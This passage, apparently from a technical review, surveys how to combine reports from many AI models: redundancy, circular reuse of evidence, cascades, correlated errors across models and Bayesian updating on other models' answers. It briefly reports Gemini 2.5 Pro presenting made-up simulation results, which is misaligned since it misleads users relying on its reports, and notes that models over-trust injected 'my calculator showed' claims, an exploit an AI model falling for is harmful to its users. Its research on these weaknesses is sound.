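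Sources that differ in accuracy need different weights. Wang and colleagues trace the standard formula to Bates and Granger (1969). For two unbiased sources A and B, the weight on A that minimises the squared error is

(σ_B² − *c*)/(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2*c*),

where σ² is each source's error variance and *c* is the covariance of their errors. Suppose B's typical error is twice as large as A's. With a correlation of 0.5, B gets no weight. With a correlation of 0.8, A gets a weight of 1.33 and B gets −0.33, and the error variance is 20% lower than A's alone. The negative weight makes sense because B exaggerates the errors it shares with A. When B's estimate is above A's, A's is probably too high as well. This could be why Douven's regression gave nine of 15 language models negative weights.

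Estimating all these relationships takes a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no sources can give 1,024 different patterns of answers, and a receiver that assumes nothing about their dependence must learn how often each pattern comes before a flood and before a dry week. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of past cases needed grows exponentially with the number of sources. But if the sources are conditionally independent, a receiver can get within ε of the best possible rule with roughly 1/ε² cases, however many sources there are. With only a short record, a receiver can often estimate no more than one average correlation for all pairs, which is a crude compromise.

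### When another report adds nothing

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a general definition of a redundant report. The title refers to the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many. Let Θ be the unknown truth, *R* the reports the receiver already has, and *Z* a new report. The new report is redundant if

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which learning *Z* would reduce an ideal Bayesian's uncertainty about Θ if the Bayesian already knew *R*. When this amount is zero, learning *Z* after *R* never changes the Bayesian's probabilities for Θ.

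A report can be redundant even if a different model wrote it, in different words and with a new argument. Redundancy also depends on what the receiver already knows. A summary of a dam inspection is redundant only for a receiver that has read and understood the inspection report.

The definition can mislead when reports are informative only in combination. In the earlier two-coin example, neither coin alone gives any evidence about whether the coins match, so each counts as redundant for a receiver with no other reports. A receiver that discarded each report as it arrived would lose evidence that together settles the question. Bara also defines redundancy for a whole collection of reports, which avoids this mistake.

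The next result concerns an evidence root, the original observation or document from which one or more reports derive. If all the reports *Y* come solely from a root *E*, then

*I*(Θ; *Y*) ≤ *I*(Θ; *E*).

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory, implies that a thousand agents that discuss one gauge reading can't extract more information about the river than the reading contains. This limit applies only if the agents rely solely on the reading. A language model that paraphrases a report may correct it using facts learned in training, which gives the paraphrase a second source of information.

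Bara also proves that a receiver can't always tell from the reports whether they are independent. Suppose the chance of a flood is 50%, two sources are each right 70% of the time, and both predict one.

- If the second source copied the first, the probability of a flood is 70%.
- If their errors are independent, it is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%.

The receiver sees the same two reports in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both. The correct answers are 14.5 percentage points apart, so the rule must be wrong by at least 7.2 points in one case. Choosing an answer at random can't bring the expected error below this in both cases.

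A receiver can still make a reasonable guess. If it thinks there is an even chance that the second source copied the first, Bayes' rule gives 75%. The proof also covers only a single pair of reports, with no record of how the sources behaved before. Over many such questions, independent sources with 70% accuracy would agree 58% of the time, while a copy would agree every time. A receiver can therefore learn whether one source copies the other if it consults the same two models every week, but not if it has only found two unfamiliar web pages.

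### One memo read 32 times

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model in the class of Anthropic's Haiku. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave figures for three parts of the business, some indirectly, and the model had to work out the total. Even the correct total was only an estimate of the company's true revenue. True revenue averaged 500, and the correct total differed from it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50.

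The first test used up to 32 reports on a single memo for each of 300 companies. Bara combined the reports as if they were independent and calculated an interval that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval contained it for 94.0% of companies with one report, but for only 26.3% with 32 reports, when the typical error was 5.5 times the stated uncertainty. The extra reports had made the intervals far too narrow, though they hadn't made the estimates worse.

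In the second test, the number of reports stayed at 16 while the number of memos varied. The intervals contained the truth for 40.0% of companies when all 16 reports came from one memo, and for 92.7% when each came from a separate memo. The overconfidence therefore came from the shared memo, not from the number of reports. In experiments that Bara cites, people make the same mistake.

Reading the same memo again can still help if the reader makes mistakes. A report's error has one part that comes from the memo, with variance σ², and one that comes from reading it, with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of *m* reports has an error variance of

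σ² + ν²/*m*.

This is the effective-number formula again, with ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²). Bara estimated σ² at about 2,519 and ν² at about 5,108 from 100 other companies. The correlation is 0.33, so reports on one memo could be worth up to about three independent reports, however many there are.

A correction based on these figures did much better than assuming independence, but its intervals still contained the truth as little as 85% of the time. The formula predicted that the error variance would fall from 7,627 with one report to 2,678 with 32. It actually fell from 9,177 to 7,510, because the model tended to misread the same memo the same way each time. Its reading errors had a correlation γ of 0.719, so the variance can't fall below σ² + γν², or about 6,190. Any number of readings by this model was therefore worth at most about 1.2 independent reports.

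When Bara accounted for the correlation, the intervals contained the truth for 94.0% to 95.3% of companies, whatever the number of reports. Bara chose this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated the correlation from the 100 separate companies, which makes the close fit more convincing.

These numbers come from one small model that often got the arithmetic wrong, and they may not carry over to better models or other documents. A model that read every memo perfectly would give the same answer each time, so its reports would have an effective number of exactly 1, even though each would be more accurate than any in the experiment. A low effective number therefore means only that asking the same source again adds little information.

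### Judging shared origin by wording

A common defence against double counting is to merge reports with similar text. Bara tested this on sets of four reports, with each set based on either one memo or four. A program replaced the explanation in each report with ready-made text, in either similar or varied wording, and left the revenue estimate unchanged. Another program then grouped the reports by how similar their texts were.

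Varying the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Going from one memo to four raised it by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researcher then tried every possible similarity threshold for grouping two texts. At each threshold, the program either merged at least 85% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or split at least 85% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

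The ready-made text contained nothing specific to any memo, so the program had almost no chance of detecting which reports shared one. The test shows that this kind of defence can fail because of wording, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Real reports may repeat an unusual phrase or mistake, which would be a useful clue that they have a common origin.

### Evidence that comes back

*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) describes a diner who gives a restaurant a poor rating online. A second diner, influenced by that rating, also rates the restaurant poorly. The first diner returns to the site, takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another poor one. Engineers call this reuse of an agent's own information "data incest".

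The same thing can happen with flood forecasts. Suppose agent A has evidence that quadruples the odds of a flood from 0.25 to 1, so it publishes a forecast of 50%. Agent B accepts this forecast, adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and publishes 60%. If A treats B's forecast as independent, the corrected multiplicative rule gives odds of (1 × 1.5)/0.25 = 6, or 86%. The right answer is 60%, because B's forecast already includes everything A knew. The formula for shared evidence gives 60% because A divides by its own odds of 1 instead of the prior odds of 0.25.

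Repeated exchanges can make two agents extremely confident without any new evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) considers two agents that start with the same estimate and take turns sending each other their current estimates, without taking new measurements. The recipient updates as if each message were independent of its own estimate. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, adds up when estimates are independent. If each agent starts with a precision of 1, the updated precisions are 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two. After ten messages the precision is 144, so an estimate of the river's height with a standard error of 12 cm now seems to have a standard error of 1 cm.

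An agent can prevent this if it keeps its old messages and knows which of them a report used. In larger networks that may not be enough. Suppose B and C both use A's forecast, and agent D hears only from B and C. D receives A's evidence twice and needs to remove one copy, but it can't work out what to remove if it never saw A's forecast. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy give a condition on the network that determines when exact removal is possible, and a method for doing it. The method requires an administrator who knows the network, and an agent reading the open web has no such administrator. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) works through a network that fails the condition and calculates the best Bayesian estimate for such cases.

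Whether loops inflate confidence also depends on how agents combine the predictions they receive. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, by Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, describes networks of 12 and 23 language-model agents that had to identify a film from short descriptive tags. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received a new tag, updated its probabilities, and then revised them after seeing its neighbours'. The results closely followed a rule in which each agent updates on its tag by Bayes' rule and then combines its probabilities with its neighbours' in a logarithmic pool.

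With this pool, two agents that both assign 50% stay at 50% however often they repeat their estimates, so a loop by itself can't inflate their confidence. However, each agent also underweights its neighbours' new evidence. Firsova and colleagues used only one model, gpt-oss-120b, and the correct film was *Pulp Fiction* in both networks, so other agents may well behave differently.

### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

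Engineers who track vehicles with many sensors often can't tell which measurements went into an estimate. Covariance intersection is a cautious way to combine such estimates. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, compare it with the usual formula for independent estimates. If two estimates of one quantity have error variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, the usual formula adds their precisions:

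1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂.

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

1/*P* = ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂,

where ω is between 0 and 1, and the receiver picks the value that makes *P* smallest. The combined estimate is *P* × (ω*x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)*x*₂/*P*₂).

If neither original estimate understates its own error, the combined one won't either, whatever the correlation. For a single quantity the proof is short. The worst case is perfectly correlated errors, which give the combined estimate a variance of

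*P*² × (ω/√*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/√*P*₂)².

The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so this is at most *P*² × (ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂), which equals *P*.

The guarantee can require giving up a lot of precision. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would reduce the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. With variances of 1 and 4, covariance intersection uses only the estimate with the lower variance.

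Covariance intersection is more useful when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one sensor locates a boat with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another sensor has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. That is twice the 0.9 that independent sensors would give, but well below the 9 that each sensor has in its weaker direction.

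For bell curves, covariance intersection is the same as the logarithmic pool. This explains why the pool leaves two forecasts of 50% at 50%, since it allows for the fact that the second might be a copy of the first.

de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, reach a similar conclusion for decisions. Their agent understands each source separately but not how the sources are correlated, and it wants the best payoff it can guarantee. With two possible states and two possible actions, such as whether a flood is coming and whether to put up barriers, it can do this by following a single source and ignoring the rest. In more complicated decisions it should combine several sources, but the number it needs has a limit that depends only on the decision.

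Such caution makes sense if false certainty would be disastrous, but it wastes evidence when the agent has good reason to think its sources are partly independent.

### Information cascades

Agents that work in sequence can pass on each other's mistakes. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had small language models update a record in 12 steps. A chain with one agent per step built up about 1.7 times as much error as arrangements in which several agents proposed each update and a judge or a vote combined their proposals.

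Agents that decide in sequence can reach the wrong conclusion even if each one reasons perfectly and has its own evidence. In an information cascade, agents rationally ignore their own evidence and follow those before them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) give a simple model of this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flood, and agents take turns announcing "flood" or "no flood". Each agent has its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time. Each hears the earlier announcements but doesn't see the sensor readings behind them.

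1. The first agent announces what its sensor shows, say "flood".
2. The second agent also announces "flood" if its sensor agrees. If not, the two readings cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the second agent announced "flood" but the third agent's sensor shows no flood. The first announcement has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second has a ratio of only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, because it might have come from a coin toss. The third agent's own reading has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying the three gives odds of 1.31, a probability of 57%, so this agent announces "flood" too.
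4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have announced "flood" whatever its sensor showed, so it learns nothing from that announcement. It faces the same calculation as the third agent, and so does everyone after it.

If the first two agents disagree, the third is in the same position as the first was, and the process starts again. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is only 0.04%. If each sensor is right with probability *p*, the chance of ending up in the wrong cascade is

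(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/(2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

For *p* = 0.7 this is about 25%, hardly better than the 30% error rate of a single sensor. A receiver that hears 100 agents in a row announce "flood" should therefore assign a probability of only 75% to a flood. If just 11 agents had announced their readings without hearing each other, the majority would have been right 92% of the time.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a starker example. One hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and A has a 51% chance of being better before anyone has private information. Ninety-nine people then receive signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the initial 51% and chooses A. Everyone after her does the same, although the signals taken together make it practically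 certain that B is better.

If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone else. Her choice was right for her but deprived the others of her information. Banerjee shows that people might all agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. This is another reason to collect each AI agent's answer before it sees any other agent's answer.

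It also helps if agents share more than their choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when people can see all the earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary ones will reverse a mistaken consensus. Sharing exact probabilities would also work in the sensor example, because a second agent whose sensor disagreed would report 50%, revealing its reading. The problem returns if agents round their probabilities to "likely" or "unlikely".

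Cascades are also fragile because they are based on little evidence. An agent whose sensor is right 90% of the time would follow that sensor even if 100 agents in the cascade had announced the opposite. If later agents know how good its sensor is, its announcement can end the cascade.

### What provenance can establish

A report's provenance is the record of what evidence, models and messages went into it. This record can reveal reused information that the report's text can't. If a complete record shows that a new report was made only from reports the receiver already has, the receiver can ignore it. If the receiver finds its own earlier forecast in the record, it can divide that forecast out. The record can also show that ten web pages took their figure from the same flood model.

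But two reports with different roots aren't necessarily independent. Bara points out that separate datasets can sample the same population, and separate sensors can be affected by the same local noise. A list of documents also won't show that two models learned the same mistake in training. Even when a record shows a shared root, it doesn't show how strongly the reports depend on each other. In the memo experiment, Bara knew that all the reports came from one memo but still had to measure how the model's reading errors were related.

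Provenance can also be false, because when receivers give more weight to independent evidence, a source gains by hiding where its evidence came from. Bara leaves open how to make honest disclosure the best policy for sources. Cryptography might let two sources prove that their evidence has different origins without revealing those origins, which could help companies and journalists with confidential sources. But even accurate provenance wouldn't show that the original evidence is correct, since it could have come from a broken gauge.

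Counting each root exactly once is also a mistake as a general rule, even with good provenance. Researchers have tried giving language models this instruction. But suppose two agents read a long report on the dam, and one finds the planned water releases while the other finds a crack in a gate. Their findings share a root, but a receiver that kept only one would lose real evidence.

Counting all reports on one memo as a single report loses less information when the agents' reading errors are more strongly correlated. If the errors in Bara's experiment had been independent, 32 reports on one memo would have carried as much information as about 2.8 independent reports, and this policy would have discarded nearly two-thirds of it. With the correlation Bara measured, the 32 reports were worth about 1.2 independent reports, so counting them as one would have been nearly right.

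## How often different models make the same mistakes

The effective number of sources depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Researchers can measure this correlation in language models by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

### Measuring shared mistakes

The obvious measure is how often two models give the same answer. This is misleading when both are accurate, because two models that are nearly always right can't disagree very often. Suppose two pairs of models each answer 3,000 questions with four options:

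| | Accurate pair | Less accurate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
| Both right | 2,430 | 1,650 |
| Only one right | 540 | 300 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 750 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 300 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 80% |
| Agreement when both err | 33% | 71% |

The two pairs have almost the same raw agreement, but only the more accurate pair makes independent errors. When the less accurate models agree, they are wrong 31% of the time, while a receiver that assumed independent errors would expect 13%.

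A better measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options, independent models would agree on 1/(*k* − 1) of the questions that both get wrong, where *k* is the number of options. With four options, this chance level is 1/3, as in the accurate pair.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose an index called CAPA that uses all the questions and subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

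CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

For models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ on questions with *k* options, chance agreement is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1). The less accurate pair has a chance agreement of 0.413, so its CAPA is (0.80 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or 0.66. The more accurate pair has a CAPA of 0. If the models' probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses those instead of single answers. Two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options then count as agreeing about half the time, whereas their single answers would count as a disagreement.

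The effective-number formula uses a third measure, the ordinary correlation between errors, with a wrong answer counted as 1 and a right one as 0. This correlation is 0.79 for the less accurate pair. It ignores whether the models gave the same wrong answer, which matters because a receiver that sees two different answers can tell that at least one of them is wrong.

Both chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true. If one wrong option attracts 80% of wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each, two unrelated models will give the same wrong answer on 66% of the questions they both get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares agreement with how attractive each question's wrong options are.

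### Evidence from 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It covers 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models answering 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

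Models make the same mistakes partly because they share origins. On Hugging Face, when two models both erred, having the same developer raised their rate of agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer raised it by only 2.2 points, and the architectures of many of those models are secret.

Accuracy mattered more on HELM. In the researchers' regression, when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both are average. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. A receiver would normally want to consult the best models it can find, but those models' mistakes also tend to be more alike.

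Public information about models can also leave out a close relationship between them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two models.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and found that these differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

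When language models rate résumés similarly, the same applicants can be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not account for the whole increase.

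### Measurements on newer models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. By the effective-number formula, ten models with a correlation of 0.53 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.46 are worth 1.9, so choosing different providers helped only slightly.

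Other tests give quite different numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The most capable judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between these judges and weaker open-weight ones was only 0.07. A weaker model's second opinion may therefore be more independent, but it is also more likely to be wrong.

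More accurate models tend to share more errors, but there are exceptions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini did best on 62 tasks, and their errors had a correlation of 0.12. The average correlation among the eight other models was 0.90.

Models also share errors when they estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Across 15 small models, the errors typically correlated at about 0.65, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Mistakes in an answer key can create such a correlation, because every model that gives the true answer counts as wrong. But the researchers flagged only 5.5% of the answers as possibly mistaken, and removing them made little difference.

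These correlations are large enough to make a vote among models much less accurate. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) analysed seven older models with accuracies from 63% to 95% and an average error correlation of 0.285. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 97% of the questions. The most common answer was right on only 88.6%, below the best model's 95.3%. Weighting each model by its record on other questions raised accuracy to 96.2%.

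*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

An average correlation, even an accurate one, may not show how often every model fails at once, as with the three judges in the previous section. Chen expanded the test to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction. Neither a vote among these models nor any rule for picking one model's answer could have got those problems right.

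### Whether shared difficulty explains shared mistakes

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Two students who have never met will both tend to miss the last problem in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the same leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

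P(model answers correctly) = σ(*aθ* + *d*).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. The method estimates *θ*, *d* and *a* from the answers. The remaining correlation is the correlation between the models' errors after adjusting for these estimates. Most of the original correlations shrank a great deal, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

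Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reached a similar result with 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. Zinner concluded that most of the shared failure was consistent with shared difficulty, and that high raw agreement isn't enough to show that models share a hidden flaw. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare. In a new test, ten models answered the same 1,500 fresh questions, and a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

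This argument is weakened by the lack of a separate measure of the questions' difficulty. The method infers difficulty from the models' wrong answers, so a mistake that all the models share can make a question look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by estimating difficulty from OpenAI's models alone. Those models then seemed almost independent of each other, because the estimates reflected what was hard for them. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers.

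Jo and colleagues also proved that a statistical model with enough hidden features for each question can fit any pattern of shared errors while treating the errors as independent given those features. Finding no correlation after accounting for the features therefore doesn't show that the machine-learning models are independent. In the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their skills in particular subjects, which the researchers took as evidence of some real dependence. For HELM, whose models are less varied, they could not tell whether the shared errors came from real dependence or from features of the questions.

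### What the adjustment means for a receiver

Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions. Three-quarters of the questions are easy, and each model gets 96% of these right. The rest are misleading, and each model gets 40% of them right. Within each group of questions, the models' errors are independent, so they are uncorrelated after adjusting for difficulty.

A receiver that can't tell the groups apart sees five models that are each 82% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.40. If it starts at even odds, all five predict "yes", and it multiplies their likelihood ratios as though they were independent, it will be 99.95% confident. It should be 97% confident. It is therefore about 60 times as likely to be wrong as it believes, even though the models have nothing in common except the questions.

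The receiver should give "yes" a probability of only 12% if it knows that the question is misleading, but it can be practically certain if it knows that the question is easy. The adjusted correlation is therefore right for a receiver that can recognise hard questions, while the raw correlation is a better guide for one that can't. Most receivers are somewhere in between. They may know that models do badly on a certain topic, but they can't use an estimate of difficulty that depends on knowing which models got the question right.

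The dispute over why models share errors still matters for deciding what to do next. If models share an error because they come from one family, asking a model from another family should help. If the question is misleading, another model will probably make the same mistake, and the receiver needs new evidence, such as a measurement or a calculation it can check.

Models can also fail together because they received the same faulty input. In Zinner's follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), eight models tried to repair corrupted records, using either the same corrupted version or versions drawn separately from the same pool. Sharing a version barely changed the average failure rate, which went from 59.2% to 59.9%, but it raised the share of records that all eight failed to repair from 4.6% to 7.0%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study departed from its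 planned analysis and missed its own criteria for confirming the effect. The results do show why an agent can't detect shared failures by checking each model's accuracy separately.

### Eight AI reviewers

Peer review is a harder test than multiple-choice questions, because reviewers write free text and even experts disagree. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with the real human reviews and decisions.

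Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers on scores as closely as the humans agreed with each other. But a panel of all eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Together, the eight reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Human reviewers are a noisy standard. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of two others across 36,464 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference. On a smaller sample, the median correlation for 20 AI models was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a single human. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) also points out that Wei and colleagues' main count of missed weaknesses doesn't credit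 the models for problems that only the models noticed.

AI reviewers don't always agree with each other. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 papers, and the rank correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result if human reviewers' errors are only weakly correlated, because the correlation between AI reviewers' errors could then be a few times higher and still allow a lot of disagreement.

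When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. A receiver that saw only the final scores would have mistaken this agreement for confirmation. The shared errors also remained after the authors' rebuttals and the final decision.

In a separate test, nine models acted as the official who decides whether to accept a paper. All nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews.

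Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses, and discouraging conformity. None made the models' judgments independent again while improving the panel's scores.

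## What language models do when shown other models' answers

Wei and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much weight the AI reviewers should have given each other's reviews, because nobody knows a paper's correct rating. Other researchers have used tasks where they can calculate how much a receiver should update its beliefs, and have compared this with how much language models actually update theirs.

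### Whether language models follow Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects several of a model's probabilities, so researchers can test whether a model follows it even if they don't know which claims are true. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, gave models pairs of competing claims and a piece of text as evidence. They measured each model's likelihood ratio, which is the probability it assigned to the evidence under one claim divided by the probability it assigned under the other. They then checked whether reading the evidence changed the model's log-odds between the claims by the logarithm of that ratio.

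Across 6,460 cases, the expected and actual changes had a correlation of 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Bigger models were generally more consistent, but all moved too little. The ten models described in most detail moved, on average, only 30% to 48% as far as their own likelihood ratios implied. These models had learned only to continue text, so chatbots may behave differently.

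Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven chatbot models on medical records. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used the answers to calculate what the second estimate should have been under Bayes' rule. The second estimate was typically off by about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In six of the seven models, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, despite the extra measurements.

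Those models had to reply with a single letter, so they had no room to calculate. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models with and without reasoning. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told each model the starting probabilities and exactly how the classes affect the results. Without reasoning, all five models strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments, and ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer.

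In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one and reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote the simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

Training is another possible remedy. Filbry and colleagues cite *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) as an example of fine-tuning models to make Bayesian updates over a series of observations. Qiu and colleagues concluded, as their title indicates, that such training helps. Recent models may need it less, since reasoning and code were enough in Filbry and colleagues' tests.

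### How a suggested answer shifts the odds

In the protein worlds, the prompt stated how to interpret each result. An answer from another model usually comes without that information, so the receiving model has to work out how much weight to give it.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this decision in more than ten million trials with 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. They first measured the probability that a model gave to each possible answer by itself. Then they showed it one suggested answer, either as a tool's output or as a remark from a user, and measured the probabilities again. If *v* is the suggested answer and *y* is any other, their law is

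new log-odds of *v* over *y* = *w* × old log-odds of *v* over *y* + boost for *v*.

For a Bayesian, *w* is 1 and the boost is the logarithm of the suggestion's likelihood ratio. In nine models doing arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was also below 1 in every test on word problems, logic puzzles and physics. The models therefore gave too little weight to their prior beliefs.

Suppose a receiver works out 4 × 28 + 15 and assigns the right answer, 127, nine times the probability of 137. A calculator then reports 137, which it is six times as likely to do if the answer is 137 as if it is 127. If the receiver gives its prior odds full weight (*w* = 1), the odds of 137 over 127 rise from 1/9 to 6/9, and it keeps its answer. If it raises its prior odds to the power *w* = 0.4, the odds become (1/9)^0.4 × 6, or about 2.5, and it switches to the wrong answer.

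Every model gave less weight to its earlier preference between the two answers when the suggestion came from a tool (0 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). At a weight of 0, the earlier preference has no effect. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from a user who wrote "my calculator showed" than from one who wrote "I believe the answer is", typically by about 18 percentage points. Anyone who can write text into the receiver's input can claim to have used a calculator, so this extra trust is easy to exploit.

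The effect of a low weight compounds when messages arrive one after another. If *w* is 0.5, three messages reduce the weight on the receiver's original log-odds to 0.5³, or one-eighth. Each message also reduces the effect of earlier messages, so the last one counts most. Kawada and Kellis found both effects in tests with two messages. A second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and an exact repeat added very little.

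The law is only approximate. In the arithmetic tests, part of the boost went to numbers near the suggested one, sometimes including the right answer.

### Mistakes the receiver was about to make

Models accepted a wrong answer more readily if they had already found it likely. Kawada and Kellis identified the wrong answer that each model gave most often to each question, and compared it with other wrong answers that were about as far from the correct one. Gemma 4 31B accepted its usual mistake in 65% of trials and the other wrong answers in 6%. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their usual mistakes 99% of the time and the others about 65%.

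Part of this is reasonable, since a Bayesian is also easier to persuade of something it already finds likely. But an answer is weaker evidence if the source often gives it by mistake, as in the earlier example with four options. A receiver that often makes a certain mistake should therefore be more cautious when a similar model suggests it, because that model may share the tendency.

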